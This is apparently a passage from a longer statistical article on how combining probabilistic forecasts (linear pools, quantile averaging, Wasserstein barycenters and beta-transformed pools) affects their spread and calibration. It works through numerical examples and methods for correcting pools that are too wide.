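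The best weights depend on how much the score penalizes width. In a simulation by Knüppel and Krüger, Y is again X₁ + X₂ + U, but X₂ has a variance of 1.5, so the second forecaster has more useful information. A weight of 0.40 on the first forecaster minimizes the pool's squared error. The best weight is 0.30 under the logarithmic score and 0.24 under the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which is the logarithmic score of a normal distribution with the pool's mean and variance. Moving from 0.40 to 0.24 raises the mean squared error from 1.60 to 1.66, but it lowers the pool's average variance from 2.80 to 2.58, closer to the mean squared error, which it should equal. Under the CRPS, Krüger's formulas give a best weight of 0.39, almost the same as the weight that ignores width.

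### Overconfident forecasters who think alike

Experts and models are often overconfident, so the extra width from pooling is often useful. But that extra width is only as large as their disagreement. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* describes how the linear pool tends towards underconfidence as the forecasters' means become more diverse, but stays overconfident if the forecasters are overconfident and not very diverse.

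We can see why by splitting each forecaster's error into a part that all the forecasters share and an independent part of their own. Let the shared part have variance s² and the individual part variance t². Each forecaster's mean squared error is then s² + t². If n forecasters have equal weights and each states a variance v,

pool's average variance = v + (1 − 1/n)t²,

pool's mean squared error = s² + t²/n.

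Only the individual part creates disagreement and averages out. The shared part does not shrink as forecasters are added, and it does not widen the pool.

Consider ten forecasters whose mean squared error is 4 but who each state a variance of 1. Their overconfidence is the same in every row of this table, and only the correlation between their errors changes:

| s² | t² | Correlation of errors | Pool's average variance | Pool's mean squared error |
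|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 2.33 | 1.67 | 0.58 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The forecasters in the first row think alike, and their pool is too narrow. Adding more of them wouldn't fix this, because even with an unlimited number, the pool's average variance would be 2, below its mean squared error of 3. Pooling can remove at most 2t² of overconfidence, which is 2 here, and these forecasters start with 3. The forecasters in the last row are equally overconfident, but their pool is far too wide.

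*Ensembles of Overfit and Overconfident Forecasts* studies a case like the last row. A forecaster or model that overfits treats random features of its data as real patterns. In the paper's theoretical model, forecasters are both overfit and overconfident, yet the prediction intervals of their average probability forecast contain the outcome too often. The paper's main practical example is the random forest, a machine-learning method that pools hundreds of overfit and overconfident regression trees.

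So to predict whether a pool will be overconfident, we need to know how far the forecasts differ as well as how overconfident the individual forecasters are. We can observe the differences before any outcome arrives, but we can estimate the overconfidence only from past outcomes. A pool whose width was about right can become too narrow if the forecasters start to copy each other.

### When another forecast is worth adding

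The score identity also shows when a weaker forecast can help. Let S₁ and S₂ be the expected scores of two forecasts, with S₁ the better one, and let d be their expected divergence. If the second forecast gets weight w, the pool's expected score is

S₁ + w(S₂ − S₁) − w(1 − w)d.

For a small w, this is below S₁ whenever S₂ − S₁ is smaller than d. The best weight for the weaker forecast is then ½ − (S₂ − S₁)/(2d), which is above zero. A pool with equal weights beats the better forecast only if S₂ − S₁ is smaller than d/2. Le Coz and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how a worse weather model can improve a pool. It has to differ enough from the better model to make up for its worse score.

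Adding a different forecast to the pool doesn't help if the better forecaster already has all the information behind it. For example, suppose the ideal forecaster issues N(μ,1) and the climatological forecaster always issues N(0,2). Their expected CRPS values are 0.564 and 0.798, a gap of 0.234, and their expected divergence d is also 0.234, so the climatological forecast should get no weight. The same holds whenever the better forecast is the true distribution given both forecasters' information, because the expected penalty for reporting any other distribution is then the expected divergence, which makes the gap equal to d.

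Wang and colleagues report that forecasts in practice usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods, so their errors seldom cancel as well as one would like. They conclude that combining is unlikely to help much when all the forecasts use nearly the same information.

Pooling can improve the score even when each forecaster states their uncertainty correctly. In Krüger's example, three such forecasters each know something the others don't, so pooling improves the CRPS from 1.05 to 0.96. A condition found by Weigel and others (2008), and cited by Le Coz and colleagues, is therefore not necessary in general. They found that combining weather models improves skill if and only if the single models "fail to capture the full amount of forecast uncertainty".

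Krüger concludes that adding a forecast to a pool of n equally weighted forecasts helps if the new forecast scores well enough and differs enough from the others. We can make this exact by treating the existing pool as a single forecast with weight n/(n + 1). The new forecast improves the pool if its expected score is worse than the pool's by less than n/(n + 1) times its expected divergence from the pool.

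The pool of the two calibrated forecasters who see X₁ and X₂ has a mean squared error of 1.5. Suppose a third forecaster joins with a mean squared error of 2, which is 0.5 worse than the pool. If the third forecast is a copy of the first, its squared difference from the pool's mean averages 0.5. Two-thirds of that is 0.33, which is less than 0.5, so adding the copy raises the pool's mean squared error to 1.56.

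If the third forecaster instead sees U and issues N(U,2), the divergence averages 1.5, and two-thirds of that is 1. The mean squared error falls to 1.33, but the pool's average variance rises from 2.5 to 2.67, which is twice the mean squared error.

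## How do other ways of averaging change the spread?

The linear pool of N(7,1) and N(10,1) has a variance of 3.25. If we average the quantiles of the two forecasts instead of their CDFs, we get N(8.5,1), which is no wider than either forecast. Quantile averaging is also a barycenter, for a distance that depends on how far probability has to move to turn one forecast into another.

### Moving probability sideways

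We can turn one forecast into another by moving probability along the axis. The squared Wasserstein distance between the two forecasts is the smallest possible total of t(x − y)² over all the moves, where t is the amount of probability moved from x to y. For two ensembles, Le Coz and colleagues write the moves as a table that shows how much probability goes from each member of one ensemble to each member of the other.

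Take one ensemble with members at 6 and 8 and another with members at 9 and 11. Moving 6 to 9 and 8 to 11 costs ½ · 9 + ½ · 9 = 9. Moving 6 to 11 and 8 to 9 costs ½ · 25 + ½ · 1 = 13. In one dimension, the cheapest moves always preserve the order, because uncrossing two paths never raises the cost. The p-quantile of one forecast therefore goes to the p-quantile of the other, and the squared distance is

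W²(F₁, F₂) = ∫ (Q₁(p) − Q₂(p))² dp,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the quantile functions and p runs from 0 to 1. This too is a squared L2 distance, as Androulakis, Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos (2026), in *Barycentric model aggregation in the Wasserstein space of distributions*, point out, but between quantile functions. The Cramér distance adds up squared vertical gaps between two CDFs, and the Wasserstein distance adds up squared horizontal gaps.

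For two normal distributions, W² is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². It is 9 for the two gust forecasts, and it rises to 169 if the second forecast is changed to N(20,1). The Cramér distance rises only from 1.89 to 11.87.

We can complete the square for quantile functions exactly as we did for densities. The barycenter has the quantile function

Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p).

Quantile functions never decrease, so their average Q never decreases either and is a proper quantile function. For the two small ensembles, the quantile average has members at 7.5 and 9.5 and a variance of 1, while the linear pool has members at 6, 8, 9 and 11 and a variance of 3.25.

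Quantile averaging is much older than its geometric interpretation. Busetti, in *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts*, traces it to S. B. Vincent in 1912, and many authors still call it Vincentization.

### The same mean and a smaller variance

The mean of a distribution is the integral of its quantile function, so quantile averaging produces a distribution whose mean is the weighted average of the component means. The linear pool has the same mean.

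Quantile averaging gives a different shape from linear pooling. In a location-scale family, such as the normal or logistic distributions, every quantile function has the form μ + σQ₀(p), with the same Q₀. Averaging these functions averages μ and σ and leaves Q₀ unchanged, so the result stays in the family, as Schulz and Lerch note. The quantile average of N(7,1) and N(10,9) is N(8.5,4), because the standard deviations, 1 and 3, average to 2. Its variance is lower than the average of the two variances, which is 5.

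Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, proved that quantile averaging gives a lower variance than the linear pool. We can find the exact difference from the completed square. The expected square of a draw from Fᵢ is ∫ Qᵢ(p)² dp, and the expected square under the linear pool is the weighted average of these. Setting the candidate function to zero in the completed square gives

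Σ wᵢ ∫ Qᵢ² dp = ∫ Q² dp + Σ wᵢW²(Fᵢ, F_Q),

where F_Q is the quantile average. The two averages have the same mean, so subtracting its square from both sides leaves

variance of the linear pool = variance of the quantile average + Σ wᵢW²(Fᵢ, F_Q).

Each gust forecast is 1.5 away from N(8.5,1), so the last term is 1.5² = 2.25, which is the difference between the variances 3.25 and 1. The two variances are equal only if the forecasts are identical.

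Le Coz and colleagues observe that the variance of a Wasserstein barycenter doesn't include differences between the models, and that information about these differences is in the leftover distance, which they do not use. The linear pool adds this distance to the variance, while quantile averaging leaves it out.

The logarithmic pool, which multiplies densities, gives a normal distribution when its components are normal. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is the weighted average of the components' precisions. These are the variances of the three averages with equal weights:

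| Forecasts | Linear pool | Quantile averaging | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(7,1) and N(10,1) | 3.25 | 1 | 1 |
| N(0,1) and N(0,9) | 5 | 4 | 1.8 |
| N(7,1) and N(10,9) | 7.25 | 4 | 1.8 |

For normal forecasts, the variances always come in this order, with ties only in special cases. The gap between the means affects the variance of only the linear pool, as the last two rows show. In the last row, the logarithmic pool has a mean of 7.3, much closer to the more confident forecast, while the other two averages have a mean of 8.5.

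This pull towards confident forecasts can still leave the logarithmic pool centred where the most confident forecast puts little probability. Vo and Valera illustrate this with three two-dimensional normal forecasts. In the first dimension, two forecasts nearly agree, with means of 0 and 1 and variances of 0.5 and 0.6, while the third has a mean of 4 and a variance of 0.2. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool has a mean of 2.5, more than three standard deviations below the third forecast's mean, and a variance of 0.35. Quantile averaging and the linear pool both give a mean of 1.67, but the variance is 0.41 for quantile averaging and 3.32 for the linear pool.

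### Where quantile averaging is wider

At every level of coverage, the central interval of a quantile average is exactly as wide as the components' intervals are on average. For N(0,1) and N(0,9), it is wider than the mixture's interval at 50% coverage and narrower at 95%, so the variance comparison doesn't hold for every interval.

The CRPS entropy, which combines the widths at all levels, is always at least as high for the linear pool as for the quantile average. Krüger shows that the entropy is the integral of p(1 − p) with respect to the quantile function. It is therefore linear in the quantile function, so the entropy of the quantile average is the weighted average of the component entropies. The linear pool's entropy is higher than this by the disagreement D.

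Krüger proves the same inequality for any proper score under which the pool's penalty is a convex function of the outcome, but also constructs an exception for a kernel score. The exception uses N(−1, 0.01) and N(1, 4) and a version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds between −0.1 and 0.1. The quantile average is N(0, 1.1025), which gives a 50% chance of an outcome below 0, the most uncertain value possible, while the mixture gives 65%. Under this score, the quantile average is therefore the less certain forecast. Krüger considers such cases untypical in practice.

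### When each average is right

The linear pool gives a 13.6% probability to a gust between 8 and 9, as both forecasters do, but the quantile average, N(8.5,1), gives it 38.3%. If the second forecast moves to N(20,1), the quantile average becomes N(13.5,1) and puts 95% of its probability between 11.5 and 15.5. Each forecaster gives that range a probability of about 3 in a million.

Quantile averaging would be absurd if one of the two forecasters were right and we didn't know which. It makes more sense if both are estimating the same distribution and their centres contain independent errors. Averaging partly cancels these errors, and the gap between the centres need not be a reason to widen the forecast because it comes from estimation error.

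Under the CRPS, reporting N(8.5,1) when the truth is the equal mixture of N(7,1) and N(10,1) adds 0.109 to the expected score. Reporting the mixture when the truth is N(8.5,1) adds the same amount, because the divergence of a kernel score is symmetric. The logarithmic score penalizes the narrow forecast more, adding 0.60 for wrongly reporting N(8.5,1) and 0.42 for wrongly reporting the mixture.

Which average scores better on a given day depends on where the outcome falls. These are the CRPS values for three possible gusts:

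| Gust | Average of the two forecasts | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.94 | 3.46 | 3.94 |
| 7 | 1.34 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 8.5 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.23 |

The linear pool always improves on the average score by D, but quantile averaging improves on it only if the outcome falls between the two forecasts' quantiles at some level, which forecasters call bracketing. For example, if the gust is 12, the medians 7 and 10 are off by 5 and 2, an average of 3.5, and their average, 8.5, is also off by 3.5. If the gust is 9, the medians are off by 2 and 1, an average of 1.5, but 8.5 is off by only 0.5. For these two forecasts, quantile averaging has the better CRPS for gusts between about 7.35 and 9.65, and the linear pool does outside that range.

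The evidence from real forecasts is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues compared quantile averaging with the linear pool on forecasts of inflation and GDP growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Quantile averaging did better whether the linear pool was overconfident or underconfident. They conclude that a distribution's better shape can make up for its being too narrow.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reports the opposite danger. It reanalyses 49 studies in which experts gave quantiles for uncertain quantities. Quantile averaging was the most informative of the weighting schemes compared, but its calibration was worse. A statistical test at the 5% level would reject its calibration in 28 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three rejections expected if it were always calibrated.

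The paper describes quantile averaging as a harmonic mean of densities. The slope of a quantile function is one divided by the density at that quantile, so averaging quantile functions averages the reciprocals of the densities. Experts in such studies are often overconfident, and a method that does not account for their disagreement cannot compensate for that overconfidence.

*CALQA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes quantile averaging as the usual way to combine models in retail, energy and cloud forecasting. It cites one study in which averaged quantiles were overconfident and another, on a large forecasting competition, in which averaged intervals were mostly too wide. If the forecasts already have the right width, the case for discarding the disagreement between them is stronger, and Knüppel and Krüger (2021) recommend removing it from the linear pool.

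### Quantile averages of calibrated forecasts

Quantile averaging reduces the underconfidence that comes from pooling calibrated forecasts but doesn't remove it. Krüger proves this for the CRPS, assuming that every component is realistic (its average score equals its average entropy). The quantile average has the average entropy of its components, but it scores better than they do on average if bracketing sometimes happens. It therefore scores better than its own entropy implies, which makes it underconfident.

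In Krüger's example with three forecasters and Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + ε, the linear pool's variance exceeds its squared error by 1.33 on average. The quantile average has the same mean but an average variance of 3.5, so its excess is 0.67, exactly half as much.

Quantile averaging has half the linear pool's excess because the three forecasts on any occasion have the same variance. The linear pool's excess comes in equal parts from a higher variance and a lower squared error, and quantile averaging avoids only the higher variance.

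If calibrated forecasters differ in their spread instead, the variance of the quantile average can be too small. When they always give the same mean but different variances, the linear pool's variance is the average of theirs, which matches the average squared error over time. The quantile average has a lower variance, so it is overconfident by that measure. This doesn't contradict Krüger's result, which is about the CRPS.

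Auto-calibration is a stricter requirement than a realistic average score. It requires the outcomes to follow the forecast distribution on the occasions when a forecaster issues it. Krüger proves that a quantile average of auto-calibrated forecasts is not auto-calibrated, under mild conditions that rule out cases such as identical forecasts. This is because an auto-calibrated forecast must have an average CRPS equal to its average entropy, and the quantile average doesn't. Linear pools aren't auto-calibrated either, so switching from one average to the other can't restore auto-calibration.

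The linear pool does preserve a weaker kind of calibration, called marginal calibration. A forecaster is marginally calibrated if their forecast CDFs, averaged over many occasions, match the long-run distribution of the outcomes. A linear pool of such forecasters with fixed weights is also marginally calibrated, because its average CDF is the weighted average of theirs. Krüger cites a proof by Tibshirani (2023) that quantile averaging does not preserve this property.

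In the example with three forecasters, the outcomes have a long-run variance of 4.5. The linear pool's forecasts, taken together over time, have the same variance, with 4.17 from the spread within the forecasts and 0.33 from the movement of their mean. The linear pool is too wide on each occasion, which exactly offsets a centre that moves too little from one occasion to the next. The quantile average has the same centre but is narrower, so its total variance is only 3.83.

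### Forecasts of several quantities

Quantile averaging needs outcomes that we can sort, so it applies to one number at a time. Averaging the quantiles for each hour or week separately does not produce a joint forecast across them. When Liu and colleagues forecast electricity prices, their averaged 80% intervals contained the price in 81% to 82% of hours, but contained the prices of all 24 hours on only 30% to 33% of days.

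The Wasserstein distance works in any number of dimensions, because we can still look for the most efficient way to move probability between points, but its barycenter lacks some of the linear pool's convenient properties. Suppose two models each forecast the wind in two coming weeks, as departures from normal. Model A has the members (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the two weeks are alike. Model B has the members (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so they are opposites. With equal weights, the linear pool consists of all four members. Matching (1, 1) with (1, −1) and (−1, −1) with (−1, 1) and taking midpoints gives one Wasserstein barycenter, with members (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

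Both models' forecasts for week 2 have a variance of 1, but this barycenter's forecast for week 2 has a variance of 0. If we had averaged the week 2 forecasts on their own, we would have got the members 1 and −1. The linear pool gives the same forecast for week 2 whether we pool the full forecasts or only the week 2 forecasts.

The example also shows why Wasserstein barycenters of small samples are too narrow. A midpoint is closer to the centre than its endpoints are on average. For equal weights, the barycenter's variance, summed over the dimensions, is lower than the linear pool's by a quarter of the squared Wasserstein distance between the samples. Two samples from the same distribution still differ, so the barycenter loses variance even when the models agree perfectly. The loss is larger in higher dimensions, where a member's match in the other sample is typically further away.

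Le Coz and colleagues measured this loss by drawing two samples from normal distributions with a variance of 1 in every dimension. The true barycenter also has a variance of 1 in every dimension. They computed the barycenter of the two samples and its average variance, and repeated this 100 times for each combination of sample size and dimension. With 50 draws in 4 dimensions, the barycenter lost more than 10% of the variance. Their weather ensembles had 21 to 51 members and four weekly values, so the same problem would have made their combined forecasts too narrow.

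They avoid it by using the normal distribution as an intermediate step:

1. Replace each model's ensemble by a multivariate normal distribution with the same mean and covariance matrix.
2. Compute the Wasserstein barycenter of these normal distributions. Its mean is the weighted average of the models' means, and its covariance matrix S solves S = Σ λₖ(S^½ Sₖ S^½)^½, where Sₖ is the covariance matrix of model k and λₖ is its weight. A simple iteration finds S.
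3. Find the map that moves each model's normal distribution to the barycenter at the lowest cost. It is a shift combined with a linear transformation.
4. Apply each map to the original members of that model, and pool the results.

In one dimension, the map keeps each member the same number of standard deviations from the mean. If the two models have means of 7 and 10 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the barycenter has a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A member at 8 in the first ensemble and a member at 13 in the second both move to 10.5, because each is one standard deviation above its model's mean.

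The method estimates only means and covariances, which is more reliable with small ensembles than fully matching the members. The members keep their relative positions, so an ensemble with two separate clusters still has both afterward. For strongly non-normal quantities such as rainfall, Le Coz and colleagues suggest transforming the data first. Otherwise the stretching can produce impossible values. For example, if the mean stays at 2 and the map doubles the standard deviation, a wind speed of 0.5 would become −1.

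The main drawback is that the moved members may lose physical consistency. Unlike the members of the linear pool, they may be sequences that no model could have produced.

### Methods in between

If the forecasts disagree partly because of noise and partly because the outcome really is uncertain, the best width may be between those of the linear pool and the quantile average. Busetti found that quantile averaging falls between the linear and logarithmic pools. The three methods differed most when the individual forecasts were biased, and in that case quantile averaging was preferable overall.

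Taylor and Meng (2025) proposed angular combining, which Krüger describes as including both the linear pool and quantile averaging. The linear pool averages CDFs along vertical lines, quantile averaging along horizontal lines, and angular combining along slanted lines. Each slanted line falls from left to right, so it meets every rising CDF once, and the average of the meeting points is a point on the new CDF.

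Suppose the forecasts are the points 7 and 10, so that their CDFs are single steps, and each line falls from a height of 1 to 0 over a horizontal distance of 3. The line from the top of the step at 7 to the bottom of the step at 10 has its midpoint at 8.5, at a height of ½. The midpoints of all the lines form the CDF of the combined forecast, which is uniform between 7 and 10. Its variance is 0.75, compared with 2.25 for the linear pool and 0 for quantile averaging. Steeper lines that fall over a distance of 1.5 give a variance of 1.31, and flatter ones that fall over a distance of 6 give 0.375. The mean is 8.5 in every case.

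*Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* takes the median of the CDFs at each value instead of the mean. With an odd number of forecasts and CDFs that rise everywhere, taking medians vertically (of the CDF heights) or horizontally (of the quantiles) gives the same result. The paper reports that the median is sharper than the linear pool, and better calibrated if the experts are independent and well calibrated. The median of N(7,1), N(8,1) and N(13,1) is N(8,1), so how far the third forecast lies above the others doesn't affect the centre or the width.

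Cumings-Menon and Shin (2020), in *Probability Forecast Combination via Entropy Regularized Wasserstein Distance*, widen the Wasserstein barycenter by adding to the transport cost a term of strength γ that favors transport plans that spread probability widely. For two normal forecasts with the same variance σ², the result is normal, with the same mean as the Wasserstein barycenter and a variance of σ² + γ/2. In the gust example, γ = 4.5 would give the linear pool's variance of 3.25, but with a single peak at 8.5.

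With γ fixed, the extra width doesn't depend on the gap between the forecasts, so it is the same for two forecasts that agree as for two that are 3 apart. This could be an advantage where disagreement predicts the size of the error poorly, as in the jointly normal case with optimal weights.

The widening also depends on the form of the penalty. Cumings-Menon and Shin report that two popular variants leave the variance unchanged or reduce it. If the forecasts are not normal, the penalty can also move the mean. For an outcome between 0 and 1, a very large γ pulls the mean to ½ whatever the forecasts are.

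The parameter γ is chosen to maximize the logarithmic score on past data. In a simple example, the estimate of γ is twice the amount by which the average squared error exceeds the stated variance σ², or zero if there is no excess. The method can therefore widen a quantile average that is too narrow, but it can't narrow one that is too wide.

Their test used 14 artificial forecasters of US inflation. Each was a statistical model based on past inflation, GDP growth and one further variable, such as oil prices or housing starts, and issued a normal forecast for the next quarter from 2001 to 2018. Plain quantile averaging did about as well as the fourth-best forecaster. A wide range of values of γ gave better results than the best forecaster. The best value was about 1.3, which adds roughly 0.65 to the variance when the forecasts have equal variances. When they re-estimated γ every quarter using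 only past data, the logarithmic score improved on quantile averaging by 0.11 per quarter over 72 quarters, with a standard error of 0.06. This is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. They did not report a score for the linear pool, which would also have widened the forecast.

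## How can a pool that is too wide be corrected?

Changing the weights is the simplest remedy, but it often can't fix the width. In the example with Y = X₁ + X₂ + U, if the first forecaster gets weight w, the pool's average variance is 2 + 2w(1 − w) and its mean squared error is 2 − 2w(1 − w). These are equal only if w is 0 or 1, so changing the weights corrects the width only if it drops a forecaster.

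We could also choose the weights partly to limit the pool's variance, for example by minimizing the mean squared error plus λ times the average variance. In this example, the total depends on w only through the term 2(λ − 1)w(1 − w), so equal weights are still best if λ is below 1, and keeping a single forecaster is best if λ is above 1. The penalty works more gradually when one forecaster is sharper than the other, because it can then shift some weight to the sharper one, though this usually makes the centre less accurate.

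### When no weights are enough

Sometimes even dropping forecasters doesn't help. Gneiting and Ranjan call a method of combining forecasts flexibly dispersive if adjusting its parameters, without changing the forecasts, can always produce a PIT variance of 1/12, whatever the component forecasts and the distribution of the outcomes.

A linear pool cannot always correct components that are too wide. Suppose outcomes follow N(0,1) and the components are N(0,2) and N(0,3). Both have the right centre but are too wide, with PIT variances of 0.054 and 0.040, compared with 0.083 for a calibrated forecast. A linear pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed component, so no weights can raise its PIT variance above 0.054.

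Correcting the pool therefore requires a nonlinear step. The available methods adjust the spread of each component, the disagreement between components, or the shape of the finished pool.

### Rescaling each component

Berrocal and others noticed in 2007 that pools of well-calibrated weather forecasts were too wide, and they shrank the components to compensate. Gneiting and Ranjan turned this fix into a general method, the spread-adjusted linear pool. If μᵢ is the median of component i, the corrected CDF is

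G(y) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(μᵢ + (y − μᵢ)/c).

The parameter c multiplies the distance of every quantile from its component's median. Setting c = 1 gives the ordinary linear pool, and a c below 1 narrows every component around its own median. Calibrated components need a c below 1, while overconfident ones may need a c of 1 or more. Berrocal and others estimated values between 0.65 and 1.03 for weather forecasts.

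For normal components, the variance of the adjusted pool is c² times the average component variance plus the variance of the means. With c = ½, the pool of the gust forecasts N(7,1) and N(10,1) has a variance of 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. The variance can't fall below 2.25 for any c, because the method doesn't change the component means. As c approaches 0, the pool approaches two spikes at 7 and 10.

This works well enough if disagreement between the forecasters accounts for a small part of the pool's width. In the example with X₁, X₂ and U, c = 0.71 gives the pool an average variance of 1.5, equal to its mean squared error. But without U, Y = X₁ + X₂ and the forecasters issue N(X₁,1) and N(X₂,1). The pool's mean squared error is then 0.5, and disagreement alone contributes 0.5 to the variance, so c would have to be zero for the two to match.

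Setting c = 0.39 still gives a PIT variance of exactly 1/12 in this case, but the resulting forecasts are poor. Suppose X₁ is −1 and X₂ is 2, so the outcome is 1. The ordinary pool has a density of 0.148 at the outcome, while the adjusted pool has a density of only 0.020 because the outcome lies between its two narrow peaks. The adjusted pool's PIT histogram has three spikes, at 0, ½ and 1, but has the same variance as a flat histogram.

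Gneiting and Ranjan prove that the spread-adjusted pool isn't flexibly dispersive either, using a counterexample with biased components. If all the components lie far to the right of the outcomes, nearly every PIT value is below ½ for any c. Values between 0 and ½ have a variance of at most 1/16, so the PIT variance never reaches 1/12. Giving each component its own c doesn't solve this problem, and they find that it seldom helps in practice unless the components differ drastically in dispersion.

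### Removing the disagreement

The centred linear pool, which Knüppel and Krüger proposed, removes the part of the width that the spread-adjusted pool leaves in place. It shifts every component so that its mean equals the pool's mean μ̄, and then mixes the shifted components:

G(y) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(y + μᵢ − μ̄).

Centring gives the forecasts the same mean, so the pool's variance is the average of the component variances. For the two gust forecasts this gives N(8.5,1), the same as the quantile average. If the forecasts are N(7,1) and N(10,9), the centred pool has a variance of 5 and the quantile average a variance of 4. Centring also keeps the tall peak and thick tails of a mixture, which quantile averaging does not.

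A centred pool of calibrated forecasts can still be too wide. In the example with X₁, X₂ and U, it has a variance of 2 on every occasion, and its mean squared error is 1.5. Like quantile averaging, centring removes only half of the excess here. We can remove the rest by also rescaling the shifted components with c = 0.87. These are the results for equal weights:

| Method | Average variance | Mean squared error | Average CRPS |
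|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.708 |
| Spread-adjusted pool, c = 0.71 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.701 |
| Centred pool | 2 | 1.5 | 0.695 |
| Centred and rescaled, c = 0.87 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.691 |

The centred pool has a better CRPS than the spread-adjusted pool, even though its average variance is wrong, because disagreement in this example doesn't predict the size of the error. The gains are small in every row of the table. A forecaster who knew both X₁ and X₂ would have a CRPS of 0.564, and none of the corrections moves the pool's centre closer to that forecaster's.

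Centring can make the pool too narrow if the forecasters are overconfident, because their disagreement may be the only thing that makes it wide enough. Centring also changes nothing when the components already share a mean, as N(0,2) and N(0,3) do above.

Trimming is a cruder way to reduce disagreement. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* proposes leaving out the forecasts with the lowest and highest means, or the lowest and highest CDF values, and averaging the rest. For example, five forecasts, each with a variance of 1, with means of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12 have an equal-weight pool with a variance of 5.24. Leaving out the forecasts with means of 6 and 12 reduces the variance to 1.67 and moves the mean from 8.4 to 8. For a pool that is too narrow, the paper proposes leaving out the middle forecasts instead.

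If all the forecasts have the same spread, trimming by means and trimming by CDF values give the same answer. If the spreads differ, the CDFs can cross, and trimming by CDF values then leaves out different forecasters at different thresholds. Trimming as far as possible leaves the median of the CDFs.

Wang and colleagues report Jose and Winkler's finding that, for point forecasts, trimmed averages are most attractive when the forecasts vary a lot. Trimming needs a reasonable number of forecasters, and with few of them the pool's width changes in large steps. It also discards an extreme forecast even when only its author has the relevant information.

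### Reshaping the finished pool

The beta-transformed linear pool leaves the components alone and changes the pooled CDF:

G(y) = B(Σ wᵢFᵢ(y)),

where B is the CDF of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. A beta distribution lives between 0 and 1, so B turns one cumulative probability into another. If α = β = 1, B(p) = p and nothing changes. The density of the corrected forecast is the pool's density multiplied by b(F(y)), where b is the density of the beta distribution and F is the CDF of the pool.

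If α and β are equal and above 1, b peaks at ½. It raises the pool's density around the median and lowers it in the tails, so the forecast becomes narrower. With α = β = 2, B(p) = 3p² − 2p³. The pool's 5% quantile then has a cumulative probability of only 0.7%, and the corrected forecast's 5% quantile is the pool's 13.5% quantile. The pool's central 73% interval becomes the corrected forecast's central 90% interval.

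The beta-transformed pool with α = β = 2 is the distribution of the middle value of three independent draws from the pool. With α = β between 1 and 2, the result lies between the distribution of a single draw and that of the middle value.

For the two gust forecasts, this correction narrows the 90% interval from 5.72–11.28 to 6.39–10.61 and lowers the variance from 3.25 to 1.84. It also moves the two peaks closer together and makes the dip between them shallower. Both forecasts give a gust between 8 and 9 a probability of 13.6%, but the corrected pool gives it 20.3%, so it no longer has the linear pool's unanimity property.

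If α is larger than β, the transformation moves the forecast towards higher values, so the method can correct bias as well as width. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that varying α and β can produce any PIT variance between 0 and 1/4, even with equal weights, if the components together cover the same range as the outcomes. The beta-transformed pool is therefore flexibly dispersive.

Flexible dispersivity concerns one set of forecasts and one outcome distribution at a time, but in practice the same pair α, β has to be used on every occasion. If both gust forecasts were N(7,1), the correction with α = β = 2 would still cut the variance from 1 to 0.45, a larger proportional cut than when the forecasts are 3 apart. In the example with X₁, X₂ and U, the pool instead needs a larger cut when the forecasters disagree.

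Cunen and colleagues propose a Gaussian pool, which converts each forecast's cumulative probability to a position on a standard normal scale, averages the positions, and converts back:

G(y) = Φ([Σ wᵢΦ⁻¹(Fᵢ(y)) − m]/s).

The parameter m shifts the forecast to correct bias, and s sets its width. For the gust forecasts the result is N(8.5 + m, s²), which has one peak, and disagreement between the forecasts adds nothing to its variance. Cunen and colleagues prove that this method is also flexibly dispersive, and they find its parameters easier to interpret than α and β.

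For ensembles, Allen and colleagues weight the order statistics, which are an ensemble's members sorted from lowest to highest. Each model gets one weight for its lowest member, another for its second lowest, and so on, instead of a single weight. An ensemble with members at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 has a variance of 2 with equal weights and 1.2 with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Larger weights at both ends would widen the forecast, and larger weights at one end would shift it.

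The pool's CRPS is still a quadratic function of these weights, so the best ones are easy to find. The continuous version multiplies each component density by its own weight function, giving w₁(x)f₁(x) + … + wₙ(x)fₙ(x). This sum can reproduce any continuous distribution with the same range as the components combined. With actual ensembles, the corrected forecast can't put any probability outside the range of the members. The method also doesn't extend directly to joint forecasts of several quantities, because vectors have no natural order.

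Allen and colleagues tested the method on wind speeds at 82 Swiss weather stations, using three weather models with 11, 21 and 51 members. They estimated the weights from two years of forecasts and tested the method on a third. The raw forecasts were biased upwards and too narrow, so the method gave most of the weight to the lowest and highest members. Its CRPS was 20–30% better than that of an equal-weight pool and 10–18% better than that of a linear pool with estimated weights.

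The researchers then corrected each model's bias and spread before pooling. This time the method gave more weight to the central members, probably because pools of calibrated forecasts are too wide. This narrowed the pool, whereas the method had widened the earlier one. The PIT histogram was flatter than with the other combination methods, and the CRPS improved by about 10%.

### The first tests

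In Gneiting and Ranjan's simulation of three calibrated forecasters, both the spread-adjusted and the beta-transformed pool nearly removed the excess width. These are the results on the same 500 test cases as before, where a lower logarithmic score is better:

| Method | PIT variance | Root mean variance | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | 1.922 |
| Spread-adjusted pool | 0.081 | 1.62 | 1.892 |
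| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | 1.886 |

The estimates were 0.78 for c, 1.49 for α and 1.44 for β. The pool's mean has a root mean square error of about 1.56, and the width of the beta-transformed pool almost exactly matched that error. Pooling improved the logarithmic score by 0.070 over the best single forecaster, and the corrections improved it by a further 0.030 to 0.036.

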